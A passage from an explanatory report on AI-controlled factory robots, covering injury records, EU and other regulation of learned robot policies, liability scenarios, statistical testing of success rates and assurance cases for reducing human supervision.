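Other makers avoid legs. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base, which keeps the robot's weight low so that it stays upright without power. An ordinary stop that cuts the power can therefore be used again. Wheels alone don't ensure this, because a robot that balances on two wheels also falls over when it loses power.

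The German company Neura Robotics has kept the legs on its 80-kilogram robot, the 4NE1. Its founder, David Reger, says that if a joint stops responding, the robot tries to recover its balance, and if it can't, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This should make the danger area much smaller than a full-length fall would. But the robot would still land on anyone kneeling at its feet, and the collapse has to work when part of the robot is already broken.

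Humanoid makers say that, to their knowledge, their robots have not seriously injured or killed anyone. This is encouraging but weak evidence of safety, because few humanoids work in factories and some of those work behind barriers.

### How robots injure people

Conventional robots have a much longer record than AI-controlled ones. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths over 26 years. In 78% of them, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the worker, and 83% involved robots fixed in place.

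The count is uncertain because US death records have no separate code for robots. Layne had to search the written descriptions for keywords and check each match. An earlier search by the same government institute found 61 deaths for a shorter period, 1992–2015, according to ISHN's *OSHA in the age of robotics*. The totals presumably differ because the two searches counted different things as robots.

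Maintenance was involved in 24 of Layne's 41 cases. The records describe the work in 17 of these, and in 12 of those 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Workers do much the same jobs when a robot running a learned policy needs help.

Several investigated deaths follow this pattern. In 1984, a worker entered a die-casting cell without shutting off the power, and the robot struck him. CDC's *Occupational Fatality* (1985) notes that the cell's barrier probably did less to prevent deliberate entry than accidental entry. Nobody seems to have recognised that the back of the robot could crush a person against a fixed pole. In another case, a moulding machine started its next cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for tools. A third worker was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it started again and crushed him.

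Non-fatal injuries vary more. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,076 claims, the largest set of robot injury claims so far. About 85% involved no more than a week off work. Six claims for permanent total disability accounted for nearly half of the $8.3 million total cost.

| Cause of injury in Ohio | Share of claims | Share of cost |
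|---|---|---|
| Contact with objects and equipment | 58% | 41% |
| Overexertion and similar strain | 21% | 27% |
| Falls, slips and trips | 11% | 30% |
| Everything else | 11% | 2% |

At least 19% of the claims involved a robot that had no power at the time. A protective stop can't prevent a worker from tripping over a cable or straining their back while lifting a gripper. Temporary workers in factories filed about 9% of the claims, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that some lacked training or didn't know the workplace.

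About 76% of the claims involved "collaborative" work, but this doesn't mean that cobots caused three quarters of the injuries. The category includes tasks such as welding and material handling, and the records begin in 2001, years before cobots became common. There were more than twice as many claims with uncaged robots as with caged ones, but more than half of the records lack information about caging, so we can't tell from these figures how much a cage reduces the risk.

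Claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues think better standards may have helped, but they counted claims rather than injuries per robot or per hour worked. Ohio also lost many factory jobs then, so the risk to each worker may have fallen by less.

More serious injuries show where the usual protections fail. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), Sanders and colleagues analysed 77 accidents that US employers reported between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots mostly cut off fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly broke bones in the legs and feet. They call for guards and sensors that can detect individual hands and feet. A scanner that detects an approaching person may miss a finger near a closing gripper.

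None of these studies separates robots with learned policies from programmed ones, and most of the injuries happened before learned policies were common in factories. The maintenance deaths are still the most relevant warning for robots with learned policies. At the example station, a robot with a 98% success rate fails 7.6 times a shift. If a worker has to enter the cell after each failure, workers enter about 5,700 times a year on three shifts a day, compared with about 280 times at 99.9%. An unreliable robot can therefore be more dangerous even if its errors never hurt anyone directly, because workers have to come within its reach more often.

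The standard protection for such work is lockout. The worker switches off the robot's power and secures the switch with a personal padlock so nobody else can turn it on. Suppose this adds three minutes to a two-minute repair. At 98%, the station then loses 38 minutes a shift instead of 15, and a worker under pressure may be tempted to skip lockout when the fix is just a quick tug on a cable. A robot that has paused because its policy can't make progress looks much like one that is switched off, but it may move again as soon as the worker frees the cable.

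A factory can remove much of this temptation by letting workers fix common problems from outside the cell. The robot could put a doubtful box on a tray that slides out through the fence, or a worker could use a screen to make it try again. Remote help creates a new risk, though, because an operator in another building could restart the arm while somebody is inside the cell. ISO 10218 therefore includes requirements for a single point of control. When a worker at the station takes control, the remote operator's commands must have no effect until that worker has left and handed control back.

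## Who may declare a robot fit for work, and who is liable?

For most factory robots, the company that built the cell has to check that its protective stops and controls work before people rely on them. No public authority in the EU or the United States inspects an ordinary industrial robot before it starts work. EU law requires the builder to sign a declaration that the machine is safe, while US federal law requires no such declaration and holds the employer responsible for the workplace.

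These rules cover safety, not reliability. A robot that drops half the nuts it picks up can lawfully carry the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements, as long as it endangers nobody. The factory has to judge for itself whether the robot is reliable enough for a task.

### From the arm to the workplace

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Britain's Department for Business and Trade has prepared rules to enforce it in Northern Ireland.

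A robot arm without a gripper or a task usually counts as "partly completed machinery", because it can't do a specific job by itself. An integrator, a company that builds robot cells, turns it into a finished machine. The employer then puts people to work beside it.

| | Robot maker | Integrator | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assesses | Hazards of the arm itself | Hazards of the whole cell, including foreseeable misuse | Risks to its own workers in daily use |
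| Documents | Technical file and assembly instructions | Technical file and instructions for use | Workplace risk assessment, training and maintenance |
| Signs | Declaration of incorporation | Declaration of conformity, and adds the CE mark | No product declaration |

The employer's duties come mainly from national workplace safety laws. But a factory that builds a cell for its own use counts as the cell's manufacturer, so it has to complete the paperwork an integrator would otherwise do and sign the declaration.

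A humanoid is harder to classify. If its maker intends it for a specific job and only the software for that job is missing, the robot already counts as a complete machine, and the maker must declare it fit for work. If the maker sells it for no particular job, it probably counts as partly completed, and whoever gives it a job must make that declaration. A maker that advertises a "general-purpose" robot may therefore pass much of the responsibility to its customers.

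Makers and integrators must keep their technical files for at least ten years. Authorities can demand the source code if they need it to check safety, but the regulation defines source code as software that humans can understand, which fits a robot program much better than the billions of parameters in a learned policy. A policy developer that supplies only software with no safety function doesn't have to sign anything under the regulation.

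### When an outside assessor must check

Under the regulation, manufacturers assess most machines themselves, including ordinary industrial robots. Part A of an annex lists six categories that always need a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Part B lists categories that manufacturers can assess themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards, European standards that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose. Draft minutes from the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, confirm that Part B machines otherwise need a notified body too.

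Two of the six Part A categories concern AI. One covers safety components and the other covers systems built into machines, in both cases those with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". For a built-in system, the outside assessor checks only that system, not the whole robot.

A learned policy that only controls how a robot packs bags does not perform a safety function. If separate scanners and speed limits protect people from the robot, the integrator can normally declare the cell safe without an outside assessor.

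The law is less clear about trained models that detect people and stop the arm. Most such models stop learning before a factory installs them, so "self-evolving" may not describe them. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that classification under the law depends on what a system is capable of and not only on when it learns, which would bring many models that no longer learn into Part A. Intertek earns money from assessments, but the wording can be read that way.

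The maker of a detector sold separately would probably need a notified body on either reading. Devices that detect people are in Part B anyway, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the regulation. For a detector built into a robot, the outcome of the dispute could decide whether anyone outside the company checks it.

The Commission's official guide might settle this, but its chapter on AI safety functions is late. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the expert group approved four other chapters in November 2026, while the drafters had not yet agreed on the AI chapter. The Commission's guide won't be legally binding in any case. Until harmonised standards appear, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical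 standards and consider the state of science, to limit their liability.

### Does a model update make a new machine?

An update can turn a factory into a manufacturer if it counts as a "substantial modification". The Machinery Regulation sets three conditions, and a physical or digital change must meet all of them:

1. The original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
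3. The machine then needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine, including a new assessment and declaration. The packaging robot illustrates which changes might trigger these duties.

| Change | Substantial? |
|---|---|
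| The factory retrains the policy to grip bags better, within the same limits on speed and space | No, because there is no new hazard |
| The factory retrains it to handle sharp metal parts and has to connect a new scanner to the safety controls | Yes |
| The factory makes the same change, but a plain fixed fence is enough protection | Probably not, because the safety controls stay the same |
| The maker installs a new version that it planned for and covered in its original risk assessment | No, because the maker foresaw it |

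Most updates to a learned policy would therefore not need a new declaration, though the employer still has to reconsider the risks to its workers. A robot maker could not easily avoid the rule by describing all future updates as "planned". Its risk assessment has to cover the hazards it can foresee from the machine's intended development, which is hardly possible for a task nobody has thought of.

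The regulation also requires a robot with self-evolving behaviour to stay within its defined task and movement space, and its learning must not alter safety settings in a dangerous way. The manufacturer must make it possible to keep records of safety software versions for five years and data on safety decisions made by software for one year. Both records are only for proving conformity to authorities. They may leave out a learned policy that has no safety function, so a factory that wants to know which version spoiled a part has to keep its own records.

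### The AI Act and human oversight

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its strictest product duties on "high-risk" systems. Ahmadi and Haas (2026) explain that AI in machinery is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment and the AI is either a safety component of that product or the product itself. A separate list of high-risk uses includes employment and critical infrastructure.

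Makers of such machines would have had to satisfy both laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of this overlap when it came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved machinery to a section of the AI Act where almost none of the high-risk duties apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German occupational safety standards commission KAN, reports that this amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

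Human oversight is one of the postponed requirements. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, and override or stop them. For machinery, this duty will apply only through the Commission's new rules and only to high-risk AI, so it will generally not cover a learned policy without a safety function.

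The Omnibus may also leave employers without a rule specifically for the people who supervise AI, although workplace safety laws still require training. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Commission does not have to carry that article over. EUROGIP likewise expects the reform's effect to depend on what the Commission writes.

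If a factory uses AI to evaluate its workers, for example from the robot's camera images, the AI Act can still apply directly because this is an employment use. The Act's duties for such high-risk uses start on 2 December 2027.

The Machinery Regulation has its own oversight rules, which start in January 2027. Designers must avoid monitoring that demands long concentration, which fits Bainbridge's warning about people watching for rare failures. Autonomous mobile machines must, where relevant, have a supervisory function that sends information to a remote supervisor. The supervisor may use this function only to start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see the machine and its working area, directly or through cameras. The machine must not operate when this function is off.

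A supervisor who chooses a grasp for a wheeled robot is doing more than the supervisory function allows. The maker would probably have to treat that as remote control, which has separate rules. The regulation does not limit how many machines one person may supervise, so a company could comply while assigning a supervisor so many that they have no time to look at them.

### The United States, Japan and South Korea

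In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates workplaces but does not approve robots. It has no standard specifically for industrial robots, but its general rules on guarding machines and locking out their power apply. Electrical equipment may also need certification from a private laboratory.

Where no specific rule applies, OSHA can rely on the general duty clause of a 1970 law, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The agency must show that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause such harm, and that there was a feasible way to remove or reduce it.

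Consensus standards matter mostly as evidence that the industry knows about a hazard and has a workable fix. An inspector can use the American robot standard, R15.06, in this way even though it is voluntary. No finished standard exists for a humanoid that might fall on somebody, so OSHA would have to use other evidence, such as a warning in the robot's manual or the factory's own reports of earlier falls.

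The fines are small for a large company. In 2025 the maximum for one serious violation was $16,550, about what a car plant loses in 26 seconds of downtime, by Siemens' figure. Wilful or repeated violations could cost ten times as much. Insurance premiums and lawsuits probably give employers and robot makers a stronger reason to be careful.

The Federal Communications Commission restricted new foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids, in July 2026. According to the International Federation of Robotics (2026), the commission based the restriction on national security and place of production, not reliability, and did not apply it to conventional industrial arms.

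Japan's safety rules require employers to fence off a robot that could endanger workers, or to take an equivalent measure. Since 2013 the labour ministry has accepted work without a fence if a risk assessment shows that contact poses no danger, or if the robot system meets the ISO standards. In South Korea, makers and importers of industrial robots have to file a safety declaration with the authorities before supplying them, and employers must have installed robots inspected periodically. Both countries wrote these rules with conventional robots in mind.

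### Software as a product

A signed declaration does not settle who pays after an accident. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

The new directive counts software as a product, including AI, so the developer of a learned policy can be liable as well as the maker of the arm. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

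This is difficult if the defect lies in a trained model, but the directive helps. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, though the company may try to prove otherwise.

Manufacturers also remain responsible for updates under their control and for failing to supply an update needed for safety. If someone else makes a substantial modification outside the manufacturer's control, that person becomes liable as a manufacturer. For machinery, "substantial modification" has the same definition as before, so a factory that retrains its robot to handle sharp parts could take on liability as well as the paperwork.

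### One loose bolt

Suppose a robot at a seat supplier runs a learned policy, and an update makes it leave some bolts loose. The robot's confidence is low for one bolt, so it sends a picture to a remote supervisor at the robot maker. The supervisor clicks "Accept" because the bolt looks fine in the picture, which can't show torque. The supplier has no separate torque check. The car maker later recalls 550 cars and spends $200 on each, for a total of $110,000.

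The car maker pays first, because it is responsible to the regulator for the whole car. It will then try to recover the money from the seat supplier under their contract. The supplier will turn to the robot maker, whose contract may cap its liability or exclude recall costs. If the cap were $50,000, the supplier would still bear $60,000 even if it proved the update caused the fault.

It is hard to call a supervisor careless for missing a fault that the picture couldn't show, so the supervisor's click adds little to the supplier's claim unless the robot maker had promised that its supervisors would catch such faults. The robot maker can also argue that the supplier chose to fasten seats without measuring torque.

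These companies cannot use the new directive to recover their losses, because it compensates only people. But if the seat moves in a crash and injures the driver, the driver can claim from the car maker and the seat supplier without proving carelessness. A claim against the robot maker would be harder, because the seat hurt the driver and the robot only helped to make it.

### One injured hand

Suppose a fixed arm stops with a snagged cable, and a worker reaches in to free it without locking out the power. A remote supervisor, who works for a separate company, can see only the wrist camera's feed, which doesn't show the worker. The supervisor approves a retry, and the arm breaks the worker's hand.

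The cell's design should be examined first, even though the supervisor made the last decision. Under the Machinery Regulation, a person at any control position must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, or the system must prevent the robot from starting while someone is in it. If neither is possible, a warning must give people time to get away. If this cell had none of these protections, an EU court could presume that it was defective, and the integrator that signed for it would probably be liable.

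The supervisor's approval would not reduce what the integrator owes the worker. Under the new directive, a manufacturer stays liable for the full damage even if someone else's actions contributed to it. Suppose the damage is €200,000 and a court finds the supervision company a quarter responsible because it told staff to approve retries within five seconds. The worker can still claim the whole €200,000 from the integrator, which can then try to recover €50,000 from the supervision company under national law. If that company is bankrupt, the integrator bears the loss.

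The worker's own mistake can reduce the payment. But a court may blame the worker much less if the factory never taught lockout, or if managers expected people to skip it to save a few minutes.

In the United States, workers' compensation would normally pay for the injured worker's treatment and part of their lost wages, whoever was at fault. In return, the worker usually can't sue the employer. They can still sue the integrator, the robot maker or the supervision company, and state law determines how the liable parties share the cost. OSHA could separately cite the employer for lockout violations. Many European countries also use accident insurance to replace most claims against employers, though the details differ.

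The supervisor is unlikely to have to pay personally in either place, because an employer is normally liable for mistakes its staff make at work. Adding a human approval step mainly to shift the blame may therefore not work. The step protects the company only if the supervisor can see the danger, has time to look and is free to refuse approval.

### Outside approval or self-declaration?

European machine makers and trade unions have disagreed about when outside assessment of AI safety systems should begin. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four industry associations asked the European Commission to postpone it by at least two years because nobody had settled what the categories meant. The European Trade Union Confederation objected in November 2025 that a delay would create more uncertainty and more unsafe machines. The associations dropped their request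 in March 2026 without giving a reason.

The first argument for outside approval is that manufacturers have a conflict of interest. A company that has spent years developing a robot wants to sell it, and buyers rarely have the means to check its safety system. The Machinery Regulation lists missing standards and uncertain risk-assessment methods as reasons to put a seriously hazardous category in Part A. Both problems apply to trained models that protect people.

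The case for self-declaration rests partly on speed. If a team releases a new version every month and an assessor needs six weeks for each, every version will be out of date before it is approved. Some safety fixes would also arrive late. Assessors also have no harmonised AI standard to work from, so two assessors may reach different conclusions about the same model.

A company that signs a self-declaration takes legal responsibility, and authorities can demand its documents and order a recall. But authorities usually look closely only after somebody has complained or been hurt.

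The regulation offers a partial solution to the problem with speed. Under a procedure called full quality assurance, the notified body approves and audits the maker's system for designing and testing its products, instead of examining each design separately. A maker with a sound procedure for updates could release them faster, though the notified body would have to trust tests it had not run.

Outside approval seems most worthwhile for the functions that protect people, because a factory can't judge how often those functions fail by watching them work. Self-declaration is easier to defend for a learned policy that stays behind a well-tested safety system. The exception is a policy that can create a hazard the safety system doesn't measure, for example by picking up a knife. An assessor who examines only the safety system could miss such a hazard, so the integrator's risk assessment has to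 cover it.

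## What evidence would justify less supervision?

Before removing the worker who watches a robot, a factory needs to know how often the robot would fail alone. A signed declaration allows the factory to run the robot cell, but it doesn't justify removing that worker. The factory can measure the failure rate by counting failures over repeated cycles, although proving a high success rate takes surprisingly many cycles.

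### How many cycles are enough?

If a robot's true success rate is p and its cycles are independent, its chance of completing n cycles without a failure is pⁿ. Suppose the factory wants 95% confidence that the success rate is above p. It then needs a run so long that a robot at exactly p would complete it only 5% of the time. Solving pⁿ = 0.05 for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 99.9%, n is 2,995 cycles, or about eight shifts at the example station with its 379 cycles a shift. For 99.99%, it is 29,956 cycles, or 79 shifts. A test that allows failures has to be longer:

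| Failures allowed | Cycles to show 99% | Cycles to show 99.9% | Cycles to show 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 299 | 2,995 (8 shifts) | 29,956 (79 shifts) |
| One | 473 | 4,742 (13 shifts) | 47,437 (125 shifts) |
| Two | 628 | 6,294 (17 shifts) | 62,956 (166 shifts) |

The factory has to choose a row before the test starts. Suppose it plans for 2,995 cycles without a failure, sees one failure, and then continues to 4,742. This gives the robot two chances to pass, so a robot that is exactly 99.9% reliable will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

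Good robots can also fail the shortest test, which requires 2,995 cycles without a failure. A robot with a true success rate of 99.95% has only a 22% chance of passing, and one at 99.99% has a 74% chance. If the test runs for 6,294 cycles and allows up to two failures, those chances rise to 39% and 97%.

The same arithmetic shows which success rates the published factory results support. AGIBOT's livestream had two known failures in about 17,000 tablets, which supports a success rate above 99.96% but not the 99.99% reported in headlines. Its earlier run of 2,283 tasks without an error supports 99.87%. If Xiaomi's July test was as short as its March test, it had about three failures in 142 cycles, which supports only about 94.6%.

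Laboratory tests are usually much smaller. *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (2026) reports 18 to 20 runs per method on jobs such as assembling control units and routing wire harnesses. Even 20 successes in 20 runs show only that the true success rate is probably above 83.2%, according to *Physical AI* (2026), which uses a slightly stricter limit than the one above. In *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026), a robot assembled a gear in 25 of 30 attempts, which gives a 95% range of 66.4% to 92.7% for its true success rate.

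### Why 2,995 cycles may count as 500

All these figures depend on the assumption that each cycle is an independent trial. But on a real line, nuts arrive in batches, and nuts from the same batch resemble each other.

Suppose each batch contains 100 nuts, and one batch in 50 has a finish that the robot can't handle at all. The robot's true success rate is then 98%. But a test of 2,995 cycles uses only 30 batches and has a 55% chance of including no bad ones, so the robot would probably pass a test for a 99.9% success rate.

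Statisticians correct for milder clustering by calculating an effective number of cycles:

effective cycles = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of cycles in a batch, and r is the correlation between the results of two cycles in the same batch. With m = 100 and r of only 0.05, the 2,995 cycles provide about as much evidence as 503 independent ones. A run with no failures then supports a success rate of 99.4%.

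*Physical AI* lists shared setups, shared operators and continuous running as other causes of correlated results. A test on one robot may depend on how its camera is mounted, and a one-week test covers only that week's weather, staff and gripper wear. The factory can reduce this problem by spreading the same number of cycles over several robots, weeks and suppliers. It should also check whether the failures came in clusters.

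### Tests that compare two policies

Robotics researchers have recently become more careful about statistics. The Toyota Research Institute (TRI) studied large behavior models, which are policies trained on many tasks at once. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones. Each real task had 50 trials per policy and condition.

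The people who ran the real trials didn't know which policy was controlling the robot. They tested the policies in random order and, before each trial, matched the objects on the table to a reference picture on a screen. These steps kept changes in the lighting or an evaluator's hopes from favouring one policy.

The TRI team trained its models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and then adapted them to single tasks. Overall, the adapted models did better than policies trained from scratch on one task, or matched them with a third to a fifth of the task data. Their advantage also grew in unfamiliar conditions. In simulation, they were clearly better on three of 16 familiar tasks in normal conditions, and on ten of 16 after the team changed things like lighting and textures.

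Broad training did not help on every task. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the adapted model failed to move the robot from its starting position in 89 of 200 runs. The team warns that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise" because their tests are too small.

Some of the study's limits matter to a factory. The team chose tasks hard enough for success rates near 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see, so the results provide little evidence about reaching 99.9%. The team also tested only one trained version of each policy. Because training involves chance, a second version trained on the same data might do better or worse, so a factory has to test the exact version it will use.

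Errors in judging whether a run succeeded matter more as robots improve. Reviewers rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real runs and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of those they rechecked. At that rate, about 69 verdicts would be disputed in a test of 2,995 factory cycles, while a robot with a 99.9% success rate would fail only about three times. A factory can't prove that success rate unless its inspection errors are much rarer than the robot's failures.

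Real trials are slow, so researchers also want to stop as soon as they have a clear answer. Stopping early with an ordinary test inflates the error rate, as in the 7.6% example. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a sequential test that accounts for repeated checks of the results. The tester sets a maximum number of trials and an acceptable error rate in advance. After each pair of trials, STEP either identifies the better policy or requires another pair.

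On a towel-folding task, two policies succeeded 56% and 92% of the time in 50 trials each, and the sequential test STEP needed 19 to 23 trials of each to tell them apart. On a task with a carrot and a plate, the success rates were closer, at 68% and 76%, and STEP could not distinguish the policies after 100 trials of each. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

A newer method, N-SCORE, can use partial credit, such as half a point for a robot that grasps a part but doesn't insert it. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, explain how it accumulates evidence:

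1. Start with an evidence value of 1.
2. Run the old and new policies once each and score both from 0 to 1.
3. Subtract the old score from the new one, multiply the difference by a weight between 0 and 1, and add 1.
4. Multiply the evidence value by the result.
5. Stop if the value reaches 20. Otherwise, run another pair.

N-SCORE compares a new policy with an existing one by updating a value after each pair of runs. If the new policy is no better, the value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the new policy scores half a point more in every pair and the weight on that difference is 0.5, the value grows by a quarter each time and passes 20 after 14 pairs. On data that included more than 4,500 real runs, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than a fixed-size test.

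*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, reports that one comparison needed 80 trials with pass-or-fail scoring but only 18 with graded scores. Adding simulated trials can reduce the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter, but only if the simulation predicts the real results well. Measuring a single success rate to within ten percentage points still takes about 100 real trials.

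These methods can help a factory choose between two versions of a policy. Partial credit is less useful for deciding whether to release one, because a nearly seated nut is still faulty. Comparisons also need more cycles when both versions rarely fail. If an update doubled the failure rate from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, an ordinary fixed-size test would need about 18,500 cycles with each version, or 49 shifts, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

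### What a count of cycles leaves out

A success rate applies only to the conditions of the test. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues tested one policy on cleaning up a spill. It succeeded 80% of the time with the familiar white towel and short blue mug, but only 28% with a checkered towel and a taller mug.

Policies adapted to one set of tasks can fail on industrial ones. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026) tested five published policies, including a version of π0.5, on simulated factory tasks. Their developers had adapted them to the original LIBERO benchmark, a standard set of simulated tasks. None of the five completed any industrial task in 360 attempts. The policies had no training on these tasks, so the result doesn't show that they couldn't learn them.

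A plain count of successes can also include runs in which the robot completed the task unsafely. *SafeStage* (2026) scores safety separately from success and finds that policies often complete a task while breaking safety rules, for example by touching something they shouldn't.

More cycles alone won't solve these problems, because the factory can't test every towel, mug and misplaced tool. It needs to explain why the test conditions match the real ones, what will happen when they stop matching, and which dangers it controls by other means. An assurance case puts that explanation in writing as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. When the argument concerns only safety, engineers call it a safety case.

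### A short assurance case for the example station

If the factory wants to stop posting a worker beside the robot that loads nuts, the main claim could be that the robot can load nuts at that station with nobody beside it, as long as a remote supervisor answers its calls and a worker can reach it within two minutes.

The claim holds only within written operating limits. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends that these limits cover the robot, gripper, sensors, workspace and types of object. For this station, they might allow one type of nut from two suppliers, one gripper model, one policy version and a set range of brightness. The station needs a way to enforce each limit. For example, a light sensor can stop the robot when the station is too dark, and a barcode reader can reject a box of nuts from a third supplier.

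The main claim then rests on four smaller ones:

| Claim | What could go wrong | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 99.9% of cycles need no help | The robot stops the line too often | 2,995 cycles without a failure, over 30 batches and three robots | A rare batch may not have appeared in the test |
| At most one nut in 20,000 leaves the station crooked | A seat comes loose, and the maker recalls cars | The robot's failure rate, plus a sensor that caught 59 of 59 planted faults | Real faults may look different from planted ones |
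| The robot waits safely after an alarm | It drops a part or blocks the line | Staged camera freezes, lost connections and bad grasps | Two faults may happen at once |
| People stay safe whatever the policy does | The arm hits somebody | Safety functions at the required Performance Level, and measured stopping distances | The robot may pick up a sharp object |

The second claim shows how combining results can require less testing than a single large test. To show directly that at most one nut in 20,000 leaves the station crooked, the factory would have to inspect about 59,900 nuts without finding a crooked one, which takes 158 shifts. Instead, it can combine two smaller tests. The first shows that the robot fails at most once in 1,000 cycles. In the second, engineers deliberately place 59 crooked nuts. If the sensor catches them all, the engineers can be 95% confident that it misses at most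 one in 20. Multiplying the two rates gives one in 20,000, and the testing takes about eight shifts.

This saving may reduce the combined confidence to 90%, because each result has a 5% chance of being wrong. The argument fails if the same problem can cause the robot to make a mistake and the sensor to miss it. For example, if both use the same camera, a reflection could make the robot misplace a nut and prevent the sensor from detecting the mistake. The sensor should therefore use a different kind of measurement, such as torque. The planted faults should include copies of every real fault seen so far, because 59 nuts tilted the same way would test the sensor on only one kind of fault.

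The last column needs as much work as the others. Somebody has to decide whether to accept each doubt, investigate it or add protection. The factory might accept the risk of two simultaneous faults if they would only make the arm stop, but put a cover over the nut bin so that nobody can drop a knife into it.

### Methods written for other machines

No existing method tells a factory exactly how to build such a case for a learned policy that handles parts. Several provide useful pieces.

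The most detailed standard is UL 4600, an American standard for products that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case instead of setting a pass mark for each test. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), used light road vehicles as its worked example and did not provide long checklists for other machines. The third edition added trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The catalogue entry for UL (2023) lists this edition as current.

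Engineers still use the safety standard UL 4600 mainly for vehicles, as in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026). A factory could apply the standard's approach to operating limits and foreseeable misuse, but its safety case would also have to cover gripping, dropped parts and faulty products. Even for vehicles, the standard describes its own requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*.

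The University of York in England has published two free guides, neither of which is a standard. AMLAS (2021) covers the machine-learning component. Its six stages are setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, developers produce evidence and an argument for the safety case. SACE (2022) covers the whole autonomous system in its surroundings, including what it does when conditions move outside its operating limits.

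AMLAS starts from the safety requirements engineers assign to the trained model. If conventional scanners and speed limits protect people, the policy that loads nuts may have no such requirements, in which case AMLAS has little to apply to. A factory can still use the AMLAS stages to argue for reliability, for example by showing that the training data include nuts from both suppliers. SACE is better suited to the station as a whole, but it is general guidance and gives no failure rates or sample sizes for handling parts. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* suggests applying AMLAS and UL 4600 to robots that handle objects, which would be a new use for both.

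ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) comes closest to covering the usual factory design. It addresses AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. The nut station is an example of the second. However, TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements.

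Its successor, TS 22440, will have three parts. Part 1 sets requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* proposes guidance for Part 2, and Part 3 gives examples. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Experts in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together, which should make it easier to combine with the robot standards. However, the series is about safety, so it won't include a method for showing that 99.9% of nuts are straight.

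For the nut station, TR 5469 is therefore most useful for the claim about people, SACE for the operating limits, and UL 4600 for finding questions the team may have forgotten. The factory has to set the reliability and quality targets itself.

### A staged release

A factory can reduce supervision in steps, with each step producing the evidence for the next. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a partial precedent, proposes that industrial pick-and-place policies meet five thresholds at once before release. It also sets operating limits from test results, such as a maximum weight of 0.94 kilograms for one type of arm.

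The following plan is a proposal for the example station, not an existing standard. Its numbers come from the calculations above, and a station with a riskier job would need stricter ones.

| Stage | Who does what | Enter when | Fall back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow running | A worker loads the nuts. The policy proposes movements from live images, and a robot practises on spare parts nearby | Engineers have tested the safety functions and completed the legal approval | Ten failures in 379 practice cycles: return to training |
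| 2. Every part checked | The robot loads the nuts, and a worker beside it checks each one | 299 practice cycles without a failure | Ten failures in a shift: return to stage 1 |
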